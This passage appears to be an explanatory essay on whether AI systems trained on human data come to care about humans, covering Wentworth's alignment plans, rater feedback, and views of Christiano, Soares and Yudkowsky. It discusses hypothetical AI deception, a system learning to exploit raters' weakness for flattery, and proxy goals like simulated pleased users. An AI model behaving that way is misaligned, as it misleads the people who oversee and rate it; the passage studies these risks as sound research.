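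But the concept a system uses for prediction may differ from the one that determines what it cares about. Some adults become fond of a chatbot they know is not a person, because all the cues that prompt affection are present. If a system acquired its concern for people entirely from conversations, it might care about anything that converses. It would then care about other chatbots, and care less about a newborn, even if it could correctly identify which was human.

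People disagree about some edges of the category "human", so there is no agreed answer to learn there. They disagree about whether an embryo is a person, for example, and their writing reflects several boundaries. The psychologist Richard Nisbett has suggested that the West drew a sharper line than the East between humans and animals, which made evolution harder for Westerners to accept. Such disagreements affect almost no ordinary cases, but a powerful system would have to decide the disputed ones somehow, and nothing in predictive learning favours the answer its designers would want.

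### An accurate concept can serve any goal

A simple model of a decision-maker keeps beliefs and goals apart. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

where P holds its predictions and U how much it wants each outcome. A better concept of humans improves P. It leaves U alone, and the same predictions can serve opposite goals. A telephone fraudster and a good nurse may be equally skilled at hearing that someone is lonely.

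Real networks may not divide so neatly, and Wentworth's hope depends on that. If training on human feedback starts from a network that already represents people's values simply, adopting that representation could be the easiest way to get good ratings. He adds that the feedback must be poor in the right way, which sounds odd.

If human raters choose between two answers 1,000 times and pick the worse one 50 times, a system trained on their choices could learn what is good for people, or it could learn to predict what the raters will choose. If the mistakes are random, neither strategy can predict them, so the second has no advantage. If the mistakes come from a weakness for flattery, a system that models the raters can match up to 50 more of their choices. Feedback must therefore be accurate enough to point towards people's values, with errors too irregular to learn. Wentworth warned that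 there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He expected the main failure to be deception, meaning that training shapes the system to look as if it works.

In his later, more direct plan, researchers would find a suitable concept inside an AI system and aim the system's planning at it. In the discussion of *the plan 2025 update*, a sceptic objected that a small edit could not replace a mind's values, because they are spread throughout it and tangled up with its understanding. Another participant pointed out that people can plan well for goals they do not share. Someone who dislikes chess can still work out how to win a game, which suggests that planning is easier to redirect than values seem to be. The sceptic granted that redirecting might work for well-defined research problems, but thought human values were a much harder target.

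### Kindness that survives and kindness that warps

Some researchers expect AI systems to retain at least a little concern for humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that people care slightly about what cows want, though they kill cows when they benefit from it. AI systems might care about humans to a similar degree. Even that much concern could matter a great deal, because a very powerful system could leave humans alone while giving up little. *Wentworth's scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* makes a related case for partial success, in which developers might get a system that shares some human values and then add safeguards, such as confining it or keeping it willing to accept correction.

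Nate Soares gave the strongest reply in 2022, arguing that human niceness is an accident of how humans evolved. Our ancestors lived in small groups and understood others partly by using their own minds as a model. A system trained in another way could gain the benefits of cooperation without caring about its partners. Byrnes's account supports this argument, since it holds that compassion requires inborn circuits that link another person's feelings to one's own. A language model can learn how kind people write without anything like those circuits.

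More pessimistic writers expect a distorted version of care. In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the taste for sweetness. Evolution favoured that taste because sugar supplied energy, but people now satisfy it with sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, a system that developers rewarded for pleasing users might come to want something that resembles a pleased user, which a simulated conversation could provide more easily than a human being. One commenter on the 2025 plan objects that concepts such as love and humour, and the way people's values change as they reflect, depend on having a human kind of mind. A system with another architecture might share human judgements in familiar cases but extend them strangely to new ones.

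AI developers have an advantage over evolution here. A baby's drives may have to attach to a rough early concept of a person, but developers usually train a network on a vast amount of human material before shaping its behaviour with feedback, so its concept of a person is already detailed by then. They can also test the network on masks, dolls and chatbots, and train it again.

That addresses the worry about an immature concept better than the worry about the feedback itself. A rating records what someone thought of an answer, and in ordinary use the people a system should care about are often the same people who rate it. To separate the two groups, developers would have to test how a system treats people who never rate anything, such as infants or patients in a coma, in situations the raters would not find out about.
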